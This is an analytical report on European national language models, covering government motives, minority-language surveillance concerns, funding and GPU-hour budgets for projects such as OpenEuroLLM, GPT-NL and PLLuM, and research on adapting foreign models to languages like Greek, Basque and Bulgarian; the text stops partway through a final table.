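Kayser-Bril compares the new models with the dictionaries and grammars that earlier states commissioned. A state needs a consistent language to address its population, and officials often codified the national language only after the state existed, as in Montenegro. On this view, a Serbian official who calls a model an instrument of "state sovereignty" is continuing an old practice.

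Lu and colleagues argue that a language model influences how people see history and national identity, so a government that relies on a foreign one may give up control over both. A government that owns the model, they argue, can keep its answers in line with "local culture and national norms". Much of that control comes from post-training, which a government can also do on a foreign open-weight model. The argument should also worry anyone who doesn't trust their government, since a government that can correct an American account of Polish history can also impose an official one.

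A second version is about cultural knowledge. Barbereau and Dom assert, without citing a test, that most of the Dutch produced by ChatGPT or Gemini is translated and therefore lacks cultural detail and linguistic subtlety. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports a test of ten models in the main languages of six countries. Domestic models did not always perform well on knowledge of their own country, and some were significantly less accurate than foreign models. A government that wants cultural knowledge should test models for it before assuming that it needs a domestic developer.

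Prestige is the one motive that hosting an existing model can't satisfy, because a minister can't present a downloaded Llama as a national achievement. Seeking prestige also makes failures more embarrassing. France's Lucie chatbot launched in January 2025 and soon went offline after generating a claim that cows lay eggs, according to TVP World's *Poland launches new AI chatbot as Polish language alternative to ChatGPT* (2025). The team behind Poland's PLLuM was more careful about expectations. "PLLuM is worse than ChatGPT," its scientific director, Jan Kocoń, told a newspaper a month before the launch.

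In Spain, national standing has a foreign and a domestic side. Kayser-Bril writes that the government explicitly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America. The 2022 plan uses softer language. Its goals include leading the world in AI tools for Spanish, but it also describes Spain as a bridge between Europe and Latin America and commits Spain to working with Latin American countries as full equals. It is hard to lead the market and work as equals, and the money and the main institutions are Spanish.

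Kayser-Bril also suggests that the Spanish government may support Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan to outdo regional governments that lean towards independence. This is speculation, and the 2022 plan is partly evidence against it. The plan allowed for the regions' own projects, including Aina, the Catalan government's language programme, but it reserved less than 3% of its budget exclusively for the co-official languages.

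### Unease among minorities

Some communities do not want machines to understand their language. Kayser-Bril reports that a language model fluent in Romani, developed without government funding, raised fears that the authorities could use it to eavesdrop on Roma people and police them more heavily. Kayser-Bril places these fears in a longer history of states intervening in minority languages for their own purposes. In the later 1930s, for example, Moscow switched most Soviet minority languages written in Latin letters to Cyrillic.

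The fear is plausible. Barbereau and Dom list forensic investigation and the automatic processing of intercepted communications among the intended uses of GPT-NL, and the national forensic institute is one of the project's three partners. GPT-NL is a Dutch model, and police can have good reasons to search a suspect's messages, but a Romani model would make the same kind of search possible in a language that few police officers can read. Public funding doesn't remove the danger, because the state that pays for the model also runs the police. Limiting police use would remove it, and so would giving the speakers a say over who may use their texts.

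### Hosting a foreign open model instead

The main objection to national models is that a ministry can download a strong foreign model, run it on its own servers and adapt it to the national language for a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. The ministry still gets privacy and protection against being cut off, and usually a more capable model than a national one.

This objection was weaker when the Dutch partners submitted their plan in May 2023. Meta released Llama 2, its first Llama model licensed for commercial use, only that July. By 2026 the choice of models was much better. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an effort to build sovereign capability by post-training an existing model. It added Welsh, which was not among the seven languages the original model supported.

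One argument for national training is that most open-weight models come without their training text, so a government that hosts one can't check that text for personal data or unlicensed books. But the makers of Jupiter-N started from a model whose developer had disclosed all its training datasets, which a government could examine before choosing the model. Disclosure still doesn't mean that every author consented, and the GPT-NL project set out to get that consent.

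The other reply is that the supply may end. Foreign companies publish their models' parameters because it suits them, and they can stop. A government could reduce this risk by switching between developers in several countries, but if all of them stopped, it would need someone in Europe who could still train a good model. That is a reason for Europeans to keep at least one capable team at work, but not for Poland, Spain and the Netherlands to have one each.

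Training at home also leaves governments dependent on foreign chips. The Swiss team trained the largest Apertus model on 4,096 Nvidia processors. In January 2025, a month before PLLuM's launch, the US government announced limits on the number of advanced chips Poland could import, though it withdrew them that May. Mark Beccue, an analyst at Omdia, a research firm that does business with technology vendors, argues in TechTarget's *The €200B gamble* that sovereignty doesn't require European-made chips. He expects the highest bidders to get the available supply. He is probably right about models already in use, since their chips keep working after an export ban. But training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, far more than serving a few ministries, so a government that trains its own models is more exposed to chip shortages and export limits than one that only hosts existing models.

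### Many small projects or one public one

Alek Tarkowski and Felix Sieker criticise separate national models but still want governments to build. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, calls ALIA, PLLuM, GPT-SW3 and similar projects important first steps, but says that on their own they are "insufficient to produce models that are both capable and ...".

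Tarkowski and Sieker's alternative is to treat AI as public infrastructure. Everyone must be able to use it on equal terms, it must serve public goals that the market neglects, and the public must have real control over it through oversight, funding or ownership. They argue that because many services now depend on a few models, hospitals and schools have to accept private companies' prices and technical choices if those companies own all of the models. The companies make these choices for their shareholders, and regulation can forbid some of them but can't supply an alternative. Tarkowski and Sieker therefore want the EU to pay for a family of permanently open models under democratic control, and for the computing, data and software around them. They would invite countries such as Norway, Canada and India to share the work.

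They define sovereignty as resilience, the ability to keep essential services going under stress, and consider full independence neither realistic nor desirable. Their case is stronger than the Polish minister's because it doesn't depend on a European model freeing Europe from American technology. Their third condition also answers the hosting objection. A foreign open-weight model may be free for everyone to use and serve public goals, but the European public has no say in what its developer does next.

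Tarkowski and Sieker are less convincing on how good the public models have to be. They want models "at or near the frontier", yet concede that matching the best commercial ones may be neither feasible nor desirable. They expect newer methods, such as training a small model on a large one's answers, to produce capable models cheaply. But if the large model is American or Chinese, the public one still depends on it.

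Defenders of national projects can point to work that only a national team is likely to do well, such as negotiating with Dutch publishers or writing tests in Galician. But the arithmetic, code and general knowledge a model needs are the same in every country, so governments could share the general training and keep text collection, testing and final adaptation at home. Spain has moved some way towards this by joining a European alliance for language technology, though it still trains ALIA itself.

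The money might also do more if governments spent it on tests and text collections instead of training. The Spanish government acknowledged in 2024 that Spanish and the co-official languages had too few tests for language models and lagged far behind English. Without such tests, a ministry can't tell whether its own model or a foreign one serves it better. Tests and text collections also help every developer, including OpenAI and Google. That is an advantage for a government that mainly wants models that work well in Galician, but a government that wants independence would in effect be subsidizing the companies it wants to stop relying on.

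Finally, a public model is worth little if nobody uses it. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 88% of the business market for models accessed over the internet, and they doubt that a state model can displace such firms where they are already well established. The first five trials of GPT-NL all involved its makers or bodies close to them. The Dutch interior ministry financed three, and TNO and the forensic institute ran the others. The Dutch government has since said in *Priority 3*, the AI chapter of its digital strategy, that it wants public bodies to make more use of open models or closed European ones. It plans to finish a policy on this by the end of 2026.

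## Who paid and how much

The builders of national models needed money for staff and training text, as well as time on a supercomputer. These usually came from different bodies on different timetables, and press reports often mention only one of the two. National ministries and the EU supplied most of the money, and EuroHPC and national computing centres most of the computing time.

### Grants from ministries and from Brussels

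The simplest arrangement is a grant from one ministry. The Dutch economics ministry funded GPT-NL, according to TNO's initial announcement, and Computer Weekly puts the public budget at €13.5 million. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) reports that the German economics ministry contributed about €20 million to Soofi, an open model for German built by six research institutes and two start-ups. That grant falls under 8ra, a European cloud-computing initiative.

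Poland's figures are the most precise because the digital ministry has to publish its grants. Minister Cyfryzacji's *Obwieszczenie Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 16 kwietnia 2026 r* (2026), the official list for 2024, records PLN 14,504,392 for PLLuM, or about €3.4 million. The list for 2025, Minister Cyfryzacji's *Obwieszczenie Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 20 kwietnia 2026 r* (2026), shows PLN 18,456,639 for the successor project, HIVE AI. The "19 million" in press reports is the planned total, which NASK's *Supporting Public Administration* gives as PLN 18,983,055. HIVE AI was a small item for the ministry, at 1.3% of the special-purpose grants on the 2025 list. By comparison, NASK alone received PLN 164 million that year for operating the national schools network.

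Portugal paid for its model, Amália, with EU money from its post-pandemic recovery plan. NOVA FCT (2026), one of the universities that built it, reports initial funding of €5.5 million and about 60 researchers. The Portuguese government's *LLM AMALIA shows Portugal's potential* (2026) gives the initial funding as "5.5 billion", an obvious misprint, and adds that another €1.5 million will follow in 2027. Minerva, an Italian model from Sapienza University in Rome, also drew on recovery funds. In such cases the money is European, but the national government decides how to spend it.

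The EU also funds language models through its own programmes. Horizon Europe pays for research, including much of the work on the HPLT text collections. The Digital Europe Programme pays to put digital technology into use, and its grants typically cover about half of a project's costs. The European Commission's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* (2024) was the programme's call for bids for an open model that companies could adapt. OpenEuroLLM's grant comes from Digital Europe.

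Governments can also work through the Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), the European alliance that Spain joined. An EDIC is a legal body that several member states set up so that a joint project can hire staff, hold data and apply for grants in its own name. ALT-EDIC is a partner in OpenEuroLLM, so it can receive EU project money as well as contributions from its members.

The table puts the main projects side by side. A dash means no firm figure from the funder or the project.

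| Project | Country | Funder | Money | Computing | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | Several | Digital Europe, partners | €20.65 million from the EU, €37.4 million in total | About 14.5 million GPU-hours, 3 million of them shared with EuroLLM | From February 2025 |
| OpenGPT-X | Germany | Economics ministry | — | — | 2022 to 2025 |
| Soofi | Germany | Economics ministry | About €20 million | Up to 1,024 processors in a Deutsche Telekom data centre | Training from March 2026 |
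| GPT-NL | Netherlands | Economics ministry | €13.5 million | — | From late 2023 |
| PLLuM | Poland | Digital ministry | PLN 14.5 million (€3.4 million) | — | 2024 |
| HIVE AI | Poland | Digital ministry | PLN 18.5 million (about €4.3 million) | — | February to December 2025 |
| ALIA | Spain | National government | — | Time on MareNostrum 5 | From 2024 |
| Amália | Portugal | EU recovery funds | €5.5 million, with €1.5 million to follow | — | Launched July 2026 |
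| Apertus | Switzerland | Public institutions | — | Up to 4,096 processors at once | Released 2025 |
| Minerva | Italy | EU recovery funds | — | Time on Leonardo | Released 2024 |
| TildeOpen | Latvia | EU competition | €250,000 | 2 million GPU-hours | Awarded June 2024 |

The sums in the table aren't strictly comparable. PLLuM's grant covers one year and GPT-NL's covers several. Amália also handles images and speech, and HIVE AI's funding had to cover trials in public offices as well as training.

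### OpenEuroLLM's conflicting budgets

OpenEuroLLM costs €37.4 million in total, according to heise online's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse*, which cites the Commission, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. The EU pays €20.65 million of this, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. The remaining €16.75 million therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as national funds or the partners' own budgets. Reports of the budget range from about €20 million to €54 million, and most of the confusion comes from mixing up the total cost with the EU's share.

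ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* wrongly attributes the whole €37.4 million to the Commission. The €54 million figure comes from 2024 tender documents, which heise online also mentions, and describes an earlier plan. *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, by the Czech journalist Sedlák, gives a figure of about 860 million koruna, mostly from subsidies. That is roughly €35 million, so it is probably the same total cost converted to koruna.

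OpenEuroLLM also received computing time, which none of these figures show. In May 2025 it won 1.5 million GPU-hours, for use over one year, on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI through a Finnish call (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). The same month, it and EuroLLM, a separate European project, jointly won 3 million hours on the Leonardo supercomputer to generate artificial training text in 40 languages, according to Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025). In December EuroHPC added more than 10 million hours on four machines. OpenEuroLLM (2025) described itself as the first AI project to get this "strategic access".

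### What a GPU-hour is worth

A GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processor for one hour. A team that wins a million GPU-hours gets an account on a particular supercomputer, with a usage limit and a deadline, but no money. It can't use the hours to pay an engineer or a newspaper publisher, and it usually can't transfer them to another machine.

EuroHPC awards this computing time through calls for proposals, which range from small awards for testing software to very large ones for leading projects (IT4Innovations, *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*). The time is free for the winners, but taxpayers have already paid for the machines. According to AGH University (2024), Poland set aside almost PLN 70 million in 2024 to expand one computing centre in Kraków for AI, with EU co-financing on top. That is about twice what it spent on PLLuM and HIVE AI together.

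Some awards are in node-hours instead. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and in most of these supercomputers it holds four graphics processors. For example, the Commission's translation service won 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo for July 2024 to July 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale*. At four processors per node, that is 200,000 GPU-hours.

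Confusing GPU-hours with node-hours can change the reported size of an award several times over. In 2024, AI Sweden and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, won time on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona to train models for 45 European languages and dialects. idw (2024) reports the award as 8.8 million GPU-hours, while ENCCS's *AI Sweden and Fraunhofer to develop European Language Models* (2024) reports it as 430,000 "GPU Node Hours". With four GPUs per node, the second figure would equal about 1.7 million GPU-hours, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

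Comparing an award of computing time with a cash grant requires a price per hour. In *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, vantuan5644, whose team won 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina in Luxembourg, values them at about 300,000 dollars commercially. Each node has four GPUs, so that is 1.25 dollars per GPU-hour. This is one user's estimate for Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, and newer chips cost more to rent.

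At that price, OpenEuroLLM's 14.5 million GPU-hours are worth about 18 million dollars, not far below its EU grant, so a budget figure that leaves out computing time misses a large part of the public contribution. Still, the allocation is not enormous. It would last about 20 months on the 1,024 processors that trained Prelude, or about five months on the 4,096 that trained the largest Apertus model.

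### The Large AI Grand Challenge

Small companies could also win computing time in the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition within the Horizon Europe-funded AI-BOOST project. It took proposals from November 2023 to February 2024, and in June 2024 the Commission announced four winners out of 94 entrants. Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge* names them as Lingua Custodia of France, Unbabel of Portugal, Tilde of Latvia and Textgain of Belgium. Each received €250,000 and 2 million hours on a EuroHPC machine.

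For that money, a winner had to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters from scratch. According to Data Phoenix, the winner could then either release the model under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings, so a prize did not guarantee the EU a usable model.

Tilde's award included €250,000 in cash, enough to pay a handful of engineers for a year. The computing time that came with it was worth 2.5 million dollars at 1.25 dollars an hour, about nine times the cash. At twice the hourly price, it would be worth 5 million dollars.

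Two million hours are enough to train a model of the required size once. An A100 running at 40% of its rated speed, which is a reasonable rate for a large training run, performs about 125 trillion operations a second, so 2 million hours give 9 × 10²³ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 30 billion parameters therefore gets

9 × 10²³ / (6 × 30 × 10⁹) = 5 × 10¹² tokens,

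or 5 trillion. That would be a respectable amount of text, but only if the team spent no hours on experiments and lost none to failed runs. A winner that wanted to try several training mixtures first would have to do so on much smaller models.

### Private money

National models have relied less on private capital than on public money, though companies do take part. Tilde and Unbabel are private firms. OpenEuroLLM includes Aleph Alpha of Germany and LightOn of France, and its co-leader, Silo AI of Finland, belongs to the American chip maker AMD. Soofi's developers trained their model in a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich instead of on a public supercomputer.

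The EU hopes that private investors will pay for much larger machines. Private consortia will design, finance, build and operate its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running models. In July 2026 the Polish government agreed to guarantee about €100 million of computing purchases from a gigafactory in Poland, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026). The guarantee equals about 4% of the total investment, which would exceed PLN 10 billion. The state would be one customer among many, and a national language project might have to compete for processors with companies that can pay more.

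### Spending on language data

Text collections and dictionaries have their own budgets, which vary even more between countries. Kayser-Bril's figures come to about half a cent per inhabitant a year in Slovakia, 70 cents in Estonia and a little over €3 in Lithuania.

Spain's government allocated €1 billion over five years to its 2022 language plan, or about €4 per inhabitant a year, and Kayser-Bril calls Spain the largest investor in language resources relative to its state budget. But AI was only one part of the plan, so not all of the money was meant for language data, and it is unclear how much Spain actually spent. The figure is therefore not closely comparable with Lithuania's annual spending, and the ranking could easily change if only Spain's actual spending on language data were counted.

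### Beside a commercial laboratory

Heise online compares OpenEuroLLM's budget with Stargate, the plan of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest 500 billion dollars in American data centres over four years. OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million was worth 38.6 million dollars at the time (Meyer, 2025, *AI's English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage*), so Stargate's planned investment is about 13,000 times as large. The comparison is unfair because those data centres would train many models and also serve hundreds of millions of users. Heise online also noted doubts about whether the partners had the money.

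The cost of training a single model is a better comparison. The leading laboratories keep the size of their best models secret, so the estimate has to start from one whose size is public. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, is one. The table compares it with Prelude, using the same assumptions as for Tilde's award:

| | Prelude 9B (2026) | Largest Llama 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9 billion | 405 billion |
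| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Operations | 5.4 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours on A100 chips | 1.2 million | 84 million |
| Cost at 1.25 dollars an hour | 1.5 million dollars | 105 million dollars |

The last two rows are estimates of what each final training run would cost on the same chips, rather than what either developer paid. Llama's run took about 70 times as much computing as Prelude's.

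The grants in the first table, counting only the EU's share of OpenEuroLLM, come to about €68 million. The computing awards to OpenEuroLLM and Tilde, valued at the same hourly price, bring the total to about $100 million. The known public support for six European efforts over roughly three years would therefore have paid for about one final training run of an American model from 2024. This comparison overstates what the Europeans spent on training, because much of their money went on salaries, text and trials in public offices, and the Llama estimate excludes all such costs. The leading models of late 2026 very probably cost several times more than the 2024 model.

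The European money may still have been enough for what it was meant to do. A team can train a useful 9-billion-parameter model for a few million dollars, or adapt a foreign one for less. Heise online also pointed to reports that DeepSeek had trained its models for much less than its American rivals spent. But a government can't expect to get a model as capable as the best commercial ones for €13.5 million or €37.4 million.

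### What small grants and shared machines meant for the builders

Time limits affected the Polish team most. Lewkowicz (2025) reports that PLLuM's developers began collecting data in February 2024, trained from June to September, fine-tuned in October and optimised the models in November, because the consortium's work was due to end that December. They had planned to release the model in December, but the ministry presented it only on 24 February 2025. By then a new consortium, HIVE AI, had started work, led by NASK instead of Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Its project ran from 20 February to 31 December 2025, according to OPI PIB.

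In those ten months HIVE AI was supposed to collect new text, train more models, build safety filters and prepare trials in the government's mObywatel app and in public offices. A one-year grant makes it hard to promise anyone a job, and it forces a team to finalize its training data early, since text that arrives in September is too late for a training run that ends that month. The ministry did renew the money, and OPI PIB's *PLLuM* quotes the deputy minister, Dariusz Standerski, announcing the second grant at the model's launch. The ministry owns all of PLLuM's results, which made it easier to hand the work to a new leader.

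GPT-NL had more time, but it could not afford to license data in advance, which would have cost millions of euros, according to the project's slides. It instead offered data owners half of the revenue from commercial licences, with the other half going to further development. The subsidy conditions also require the project to recover its running costs, so it supplies the parameters on request and for a fee, while Prelude is free to download. This puts GPT-NL at a disadvantage in attracting users, because a Dutch city council can try a foreign open-weight model for free.

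Computer Weekly judges that €13.5 million is too little to scale GPT-NL up to complement or compete with the leading models. Lokke Moerel, the project's legal adviser, sees a wider Dutch habit of experimenting well and then failing to keep investing. There are some signs of continued support. The interior ministry now leads the government's work on GPT-NL, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), but the trials it finances don't pay for training a successor. Soofi is in a similar position. Its consortium wants to build larger models next, if the project continues.

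OpenEuroLLM's main difficulty was computing time. On a shared supercomputer, a team submits a job and a scheduling program starts it when enough processors are free. Jobs usually have a time limit, so unless the centre reserves processors for the team, it has to save a run of several weeks partway through, stop it and rejoin the queue. Having hours on four different machines adds work. LUMI uses AMD chips and Leonardo uses Nvidia chips, for example, and software tuned for one may not run well on the other. The consortium spent part of its first year on tools for training and testing across several centres, and on copying the same text collections to each (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

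The largest award came ten months after the project started, but in March 2026 the project's leader, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, said that significant challenges remained, "especially in securing more compute for creating the final models". The consortium was then aiming for a model with 8 billion parameters "by next summer", with a larger one to follow. Prelude 9B came out in December 2026, 22 months into the project. EuroLLM's next stage also depends on an award of computing time, which is 2 million GPU-hours on Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*.

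### What the Polish auditors checked

Poland's state audit office, NIK, examined the digital ministry's 2025 budget, which includes HIVE AI's grant, in *Wykonanie budżetu państwa w 2025 r. w części 27* (2026). NIK gave the ministry a positive overall assessment and reported no wasteful spending, but criticised it for failing to publish in 2025 the legally required list of bodies it had subsidised. The list showing PLLuM's 2024 grant appeared only in April 2026, nearly 14 months after the model's launch.

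The auditors examined eight of 66 grant agreements in detail. In six of them, the ministry had refunded costs that recipients incurred before signing, PLN 52.3 million in all. NIK accepted that this was meant to keep public tasks going when a grant did not arrive at the start of the year, but warned that court rulings made the practice legally risky for both sides. Any team that depends on annual grants could face the same choice between stopping work in January and spending money it may not get back. HIVE AI is not among the grants the auditors name as examples, so their favourable verdict is little evidence of whether Poland got good value from its language models.

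## Adapting a foreign model to a national language, 2023 to 2026

A team with a small grant can get a usable model much sooner by continuing to pretrain a foreign model than by training its own, although starting from scratch may be better with a large enough token budget. Researchers at the University of Tartu and other Estonian institutions used about 10,600 GPU-hours to train the main version of their model, *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026). That is about a hundredth of the estimate for Prelude, though on different chips. All their experiments together took roughly 100,000 GPU-hours, so the main version accounted for only about a tenth of the compute.

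These projects have to preserve the foreign model's English and general ability while adding the new language. The two aims partly align, because a model that loses general ability usually does worse on tests in the national language too.

### From Llama to a Greek model

The Greek model Krikri went through every step of the usual procedure. Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025) at the Athena Research Center in Athens built it from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and describe the process in *Krikri*.

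Developers must first choose a base model. For Estonian, a model that already knew some of the language wasn't clearly a better choice. Dorkin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and the Swiss model Apertus on the same kind of text mixture. About 40% of Apertus's original training text was not in English. It started almost ten points ahead of Llama in Estonian but finished 1.5 points behind. Estonian-speaking students who compared the finished chatbots also preferred the one based on Llama. The study compared only one pair of models, and the team had designed the mixture to resemble Llama's original training text, which may have favoured Llama.

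The Greek team collected 56.7 billion tokens of Greek. After it repeated text from the best sources, the training mixture was 60% Greek, 23% English, 8% translations between Greek or English and other languages, and 9% mathematics and code. More text does not always produce a better model. In preliminary Estonian-only runs, 8.6 billion tokens from the Estonian National Corpus, which includes literature and academic writing, gave an average score of 62.2 on seven tests. Two larger collections of mostly web text, with 15.9 and 19.1 billion tokens, gave 61.3 and 59.6. A manual check of one of these larger collections found many badly machine-translated websites.

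The team can then extend the vocabulary. Llama's tokeniser uses 2.73 tokens per Greek word, and the Greek team brought this down to 1.65 by adding 20,992 tokens. English stayed at 1.33. A new token has no trained parameters, so they gave each one the average of the parameters of the pieces it replaced. They then froze the rest of the model and trained only the new parameters on 5 billion tokens, to preserve the model's existing abilities.

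Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) built the Polish model Bielik with the open-science project SpeakLeash and a public computing centre in Kraków. They kept the tokeniser they inherited from the French company Mistral because the model covers more than 30 languages. Their paper, *Bielik 11B v3*, compares several tokenisers using the preamble to the Polish constitution. Mistral's takes 3.22 tokens per Polish word. A Polish tokeniser of about the same size takes 1.48, but it raises the English figure from 1.28 to 1.93. With Mistral's tokeniser, Polish users therefore pay for about twice as many tokens as they would with the Polish one. The Greek team avoided this trade-off by enlarging its model's original vocabulary instead of replacing it.

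Training also needs a new learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of pretraining, so a team that continues from there has to raise it again and then gradually lower it. The projects' peak rates ranged from 0.00001 in the Bulgarian experiments to 0.0001 in the Basque ones. With a higher rate, the model learns the language faster but usually forgets more of its earlier training.

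The Greek team began with text they thought resembled Llama's training data, then gradually shifted towards Greek, occasionally returning to short stretches of English or code. This took about 50 days on 16 Nvidia processors. They finished pretraining with 3.5 billion tokens of their best text, including questions and answers that stronger models had written from selected documents. Adding the questions and answers raised the average Greek score by 2.1 points over the previous stage and brought the English score back above Llama's.

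The team then post-trained the base model into a chatbot, using about 1.5 million examples of instructions and responses, followed by 92,000 comparisons between a better and a worse answer. Little Greek material of this kind existed, so the team translated English examples and used other models to generate new ones.

### Why a model forgets

A language model has no separate compartment for each language. The same parameters that help it predict English also help it predict Basque, so an update that improves one can damage the other. If a share r of the training text is replay, training minimises

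L = (1 − r) L_new + r L_old

where L_new is the loss on the new text and L_old the loss on text like the original. With r = 0, nothing in the training penalises damage to the old abilities. The updates are also most disruptive at the start, when the model predicts the new language badly and the training pushes hard to change it.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), at the University of the Basque Country, studied this process in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose training text was less than 0.005% Basque. They continued training one copy on Basque alone and another on 80% Basque and 20% English. Both runs lasted 10,000 steps, or about 10.5 billion tokens, so the mixed run used a fifth less Basque.

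They measured perplexity on held-out Basque text, where lower is better. They also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions written in Basque, including trivia, public examinations and reading comprehension, where guessing would score 25.6%. A third test, which they made themselves, contains no natural language. The model gets a few lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one of its members, such as the largest number, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new list.

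| Llama 2 7B | Basque perplexity | Basque questions, % correct | Pattern test, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |
| Basque and 20% English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| English in the first 10% of steps only | 3.08 | 35.12 | 42.94 |
| Basque only, with weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.89 | 42.66 |
| Basque only, LoRA | 3.68 | 28.03 | 39.61 |
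| Basque only, half the learning rate | 8.76 | 27.98 | 26.43 |
| Basque only, a tenth of the learning rate | 8.29 | 27.42 | 29.43 |

The models from the first two runs predicted Basque about equally well, but the one trained only on Basque could hardly use that ability to answer the questions. Answering them also requires working out from the examples in the prompt what kind of answer to give, and training on Basque alone damaged that skill.

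Without English, the pattern score dropped almost to zero in the first few steps and recovered only partly. The Basque-only run's parameters moved further from their starting values in the first ten steps than the mixed run's did in all 10,000. The effect on the Basque questions appeared much later, between steps 2,000 and 4,000, when the mixed run gained eight points and the Basque-only run did not. A team that tracked only its Basque loss would have missed the problem, because ordinary Basque text seldom resembles an exam with worked examples.

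English therefore helped by slowing the change at the start, not by teaching the model Basque. Including English in only the first 1,000 steps worked as well as including it throughout training. Other familiar text might have had the same effect, but the researchers tried only English.

The benefit of adding English also depended on the base model. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding English raised the Basque score from 35.2 to 42.5. With Llama 3.1, which was already better at Basque, the score rose only from 54.8 to 55.8, a difference that could be chance. In the same comparison for Arabic and Indonesian, the mixture scored 1.7 and 3.9 points higher. A project that starts from a recent model should expect a smaller benefit than the Basque gain with Llama 2. Elhady and colleagues did not test the models' English, so their study shows why replay helps the new language but not how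 much of their English the models keep.

### Smaller changes to the parameters

Lowering the learning rate did not prevent the forgetting when the training included no English, although smaller updates might help if large early changes are the cause. At a tenth of the original rate, the updates were so small that the model learned far less Basque and answered the questions no better than before training. Its pattern score still fell by 15 points, with no English text in the training to protect that skill.

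LoRA, a cheaper method of training, freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. The model trained this way kept most of the pattern score, but its score on Basque questions barely changed.

Weight averaging did much better. After each step, the researchers replaced the parameters with an average weighted 92% towards their previous values and 8% towards their new ones. This recovered nearly all the benefit of English on the Basque questions and the pattern test. It recovered only part of the benefit on mathematics problems in Basque, where the model answered 5.6% correctly, compared with 9.6% for the mixed run and 1.9% for Basque alone.

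This result is hard to reconcile with the failed learning rates. As printed, the formula moves only 8% of the way at every step, which is the same as cutting the learning rate to 8% of its value, close to the setting that failed. The software may have worked differently from the printed formula, or the early learning-rate experiments may have differed in some other way. Until someone repeats the experiment, the evidence for replay is stronger than the evidence for weight averaging.

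INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute behind BgGPT, developed a different kind of averaging called branch-and-merge. Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*. They split the training text into eight slices and trained two copies of the model, each on a different slice. They then averaged the two copies' parameters and, starting from the averaged model, repeated the process with the next pair of slices.

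The reasoning is that each copy's change consists of a useful part and a random error. Averaging K copies keeps the useful part and shrinks the typical error by a factor of √K, or about 1.4 for two copies. The model also changes in four successive rounds instead of eight, so it ends up closer to where it started. In the Bulgarian experiment, the parameters moved about two thirds as far as in ordinary training.

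| Llama 3 8B | Bulgarian, average of 12 tests | English, average of 9 tests | Loss on English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 44.2 | 63.9 | 2.042 |
| Ordinary continued pretraining | 53.1 | 64.8 | 2.138 |
| Half the learning rate | 52.6 | 65.1 | 2.098 |
| Branch-and-merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 2.097 |

The English scores rose although the English loss got worse. Alexandrov and colleagues relied on the loss to measure forgetting because their replay text contained instructions with answers, which can improve test scores. By that measure, branch-and-merge caused no less forgetting than training at half the learning rate. Its advantage in test scores over that simpler remedy was useful but modest, at 0.8 points in Bulgarian and 1.2 in English. According to Roussis and colleagues, INSAIT then used the method for a released BgGPT model with 27 billion parameters, based on Google's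 Gemma 2 and trained on over 100 billion tokens of Bulgarian and English.

### What to replay

The choice of replay text made a much larger difference than the merging. Most companies do not publish their training data, so a team has to guess what the original text was like. The Bulgarian team compared two guesses: 10 billion tokens of English web pages, and 17 billion tokens of web pages, Wikipedia, code, and instructions with answers, many of them about mathematics.

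With ordinary training on Mistral 7B, the web pages alone raised the Bulgarian average only from 43.1 to 43.7, while English fell from 59.8 to 51.4. With the more varied replay, Bulgarian reached 52.2 and English 62.0. Some of that difference comes from practice for the tests. For example, the score on the Bulgarian version of a school mathematics test rose from 29% to 66%, and the replay included worked mathematics problems. But the richer mixture also reduced the English loss, which practice for the tests would not explain as easily.

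The Estonian team followed the same approach. Its main mixture held 35.7 billion tokens, of which only 8.6 billion were Estonian. The rest were 6.9 billion tokens of synthetic English text, 3.3 billion of code, 9.5 billion of mathematics, and 7.4 billion of web documents with added instructions. To soften the change, the team first trained on a warm-up mixture of about 12 billion tokens, about 5% of them Estonian. It also trained a version of Llama on the Estonian text alone.

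| | Estonian, average of 8 tests | English, average of 3 tests | Translation into Estonian | Translation into English |
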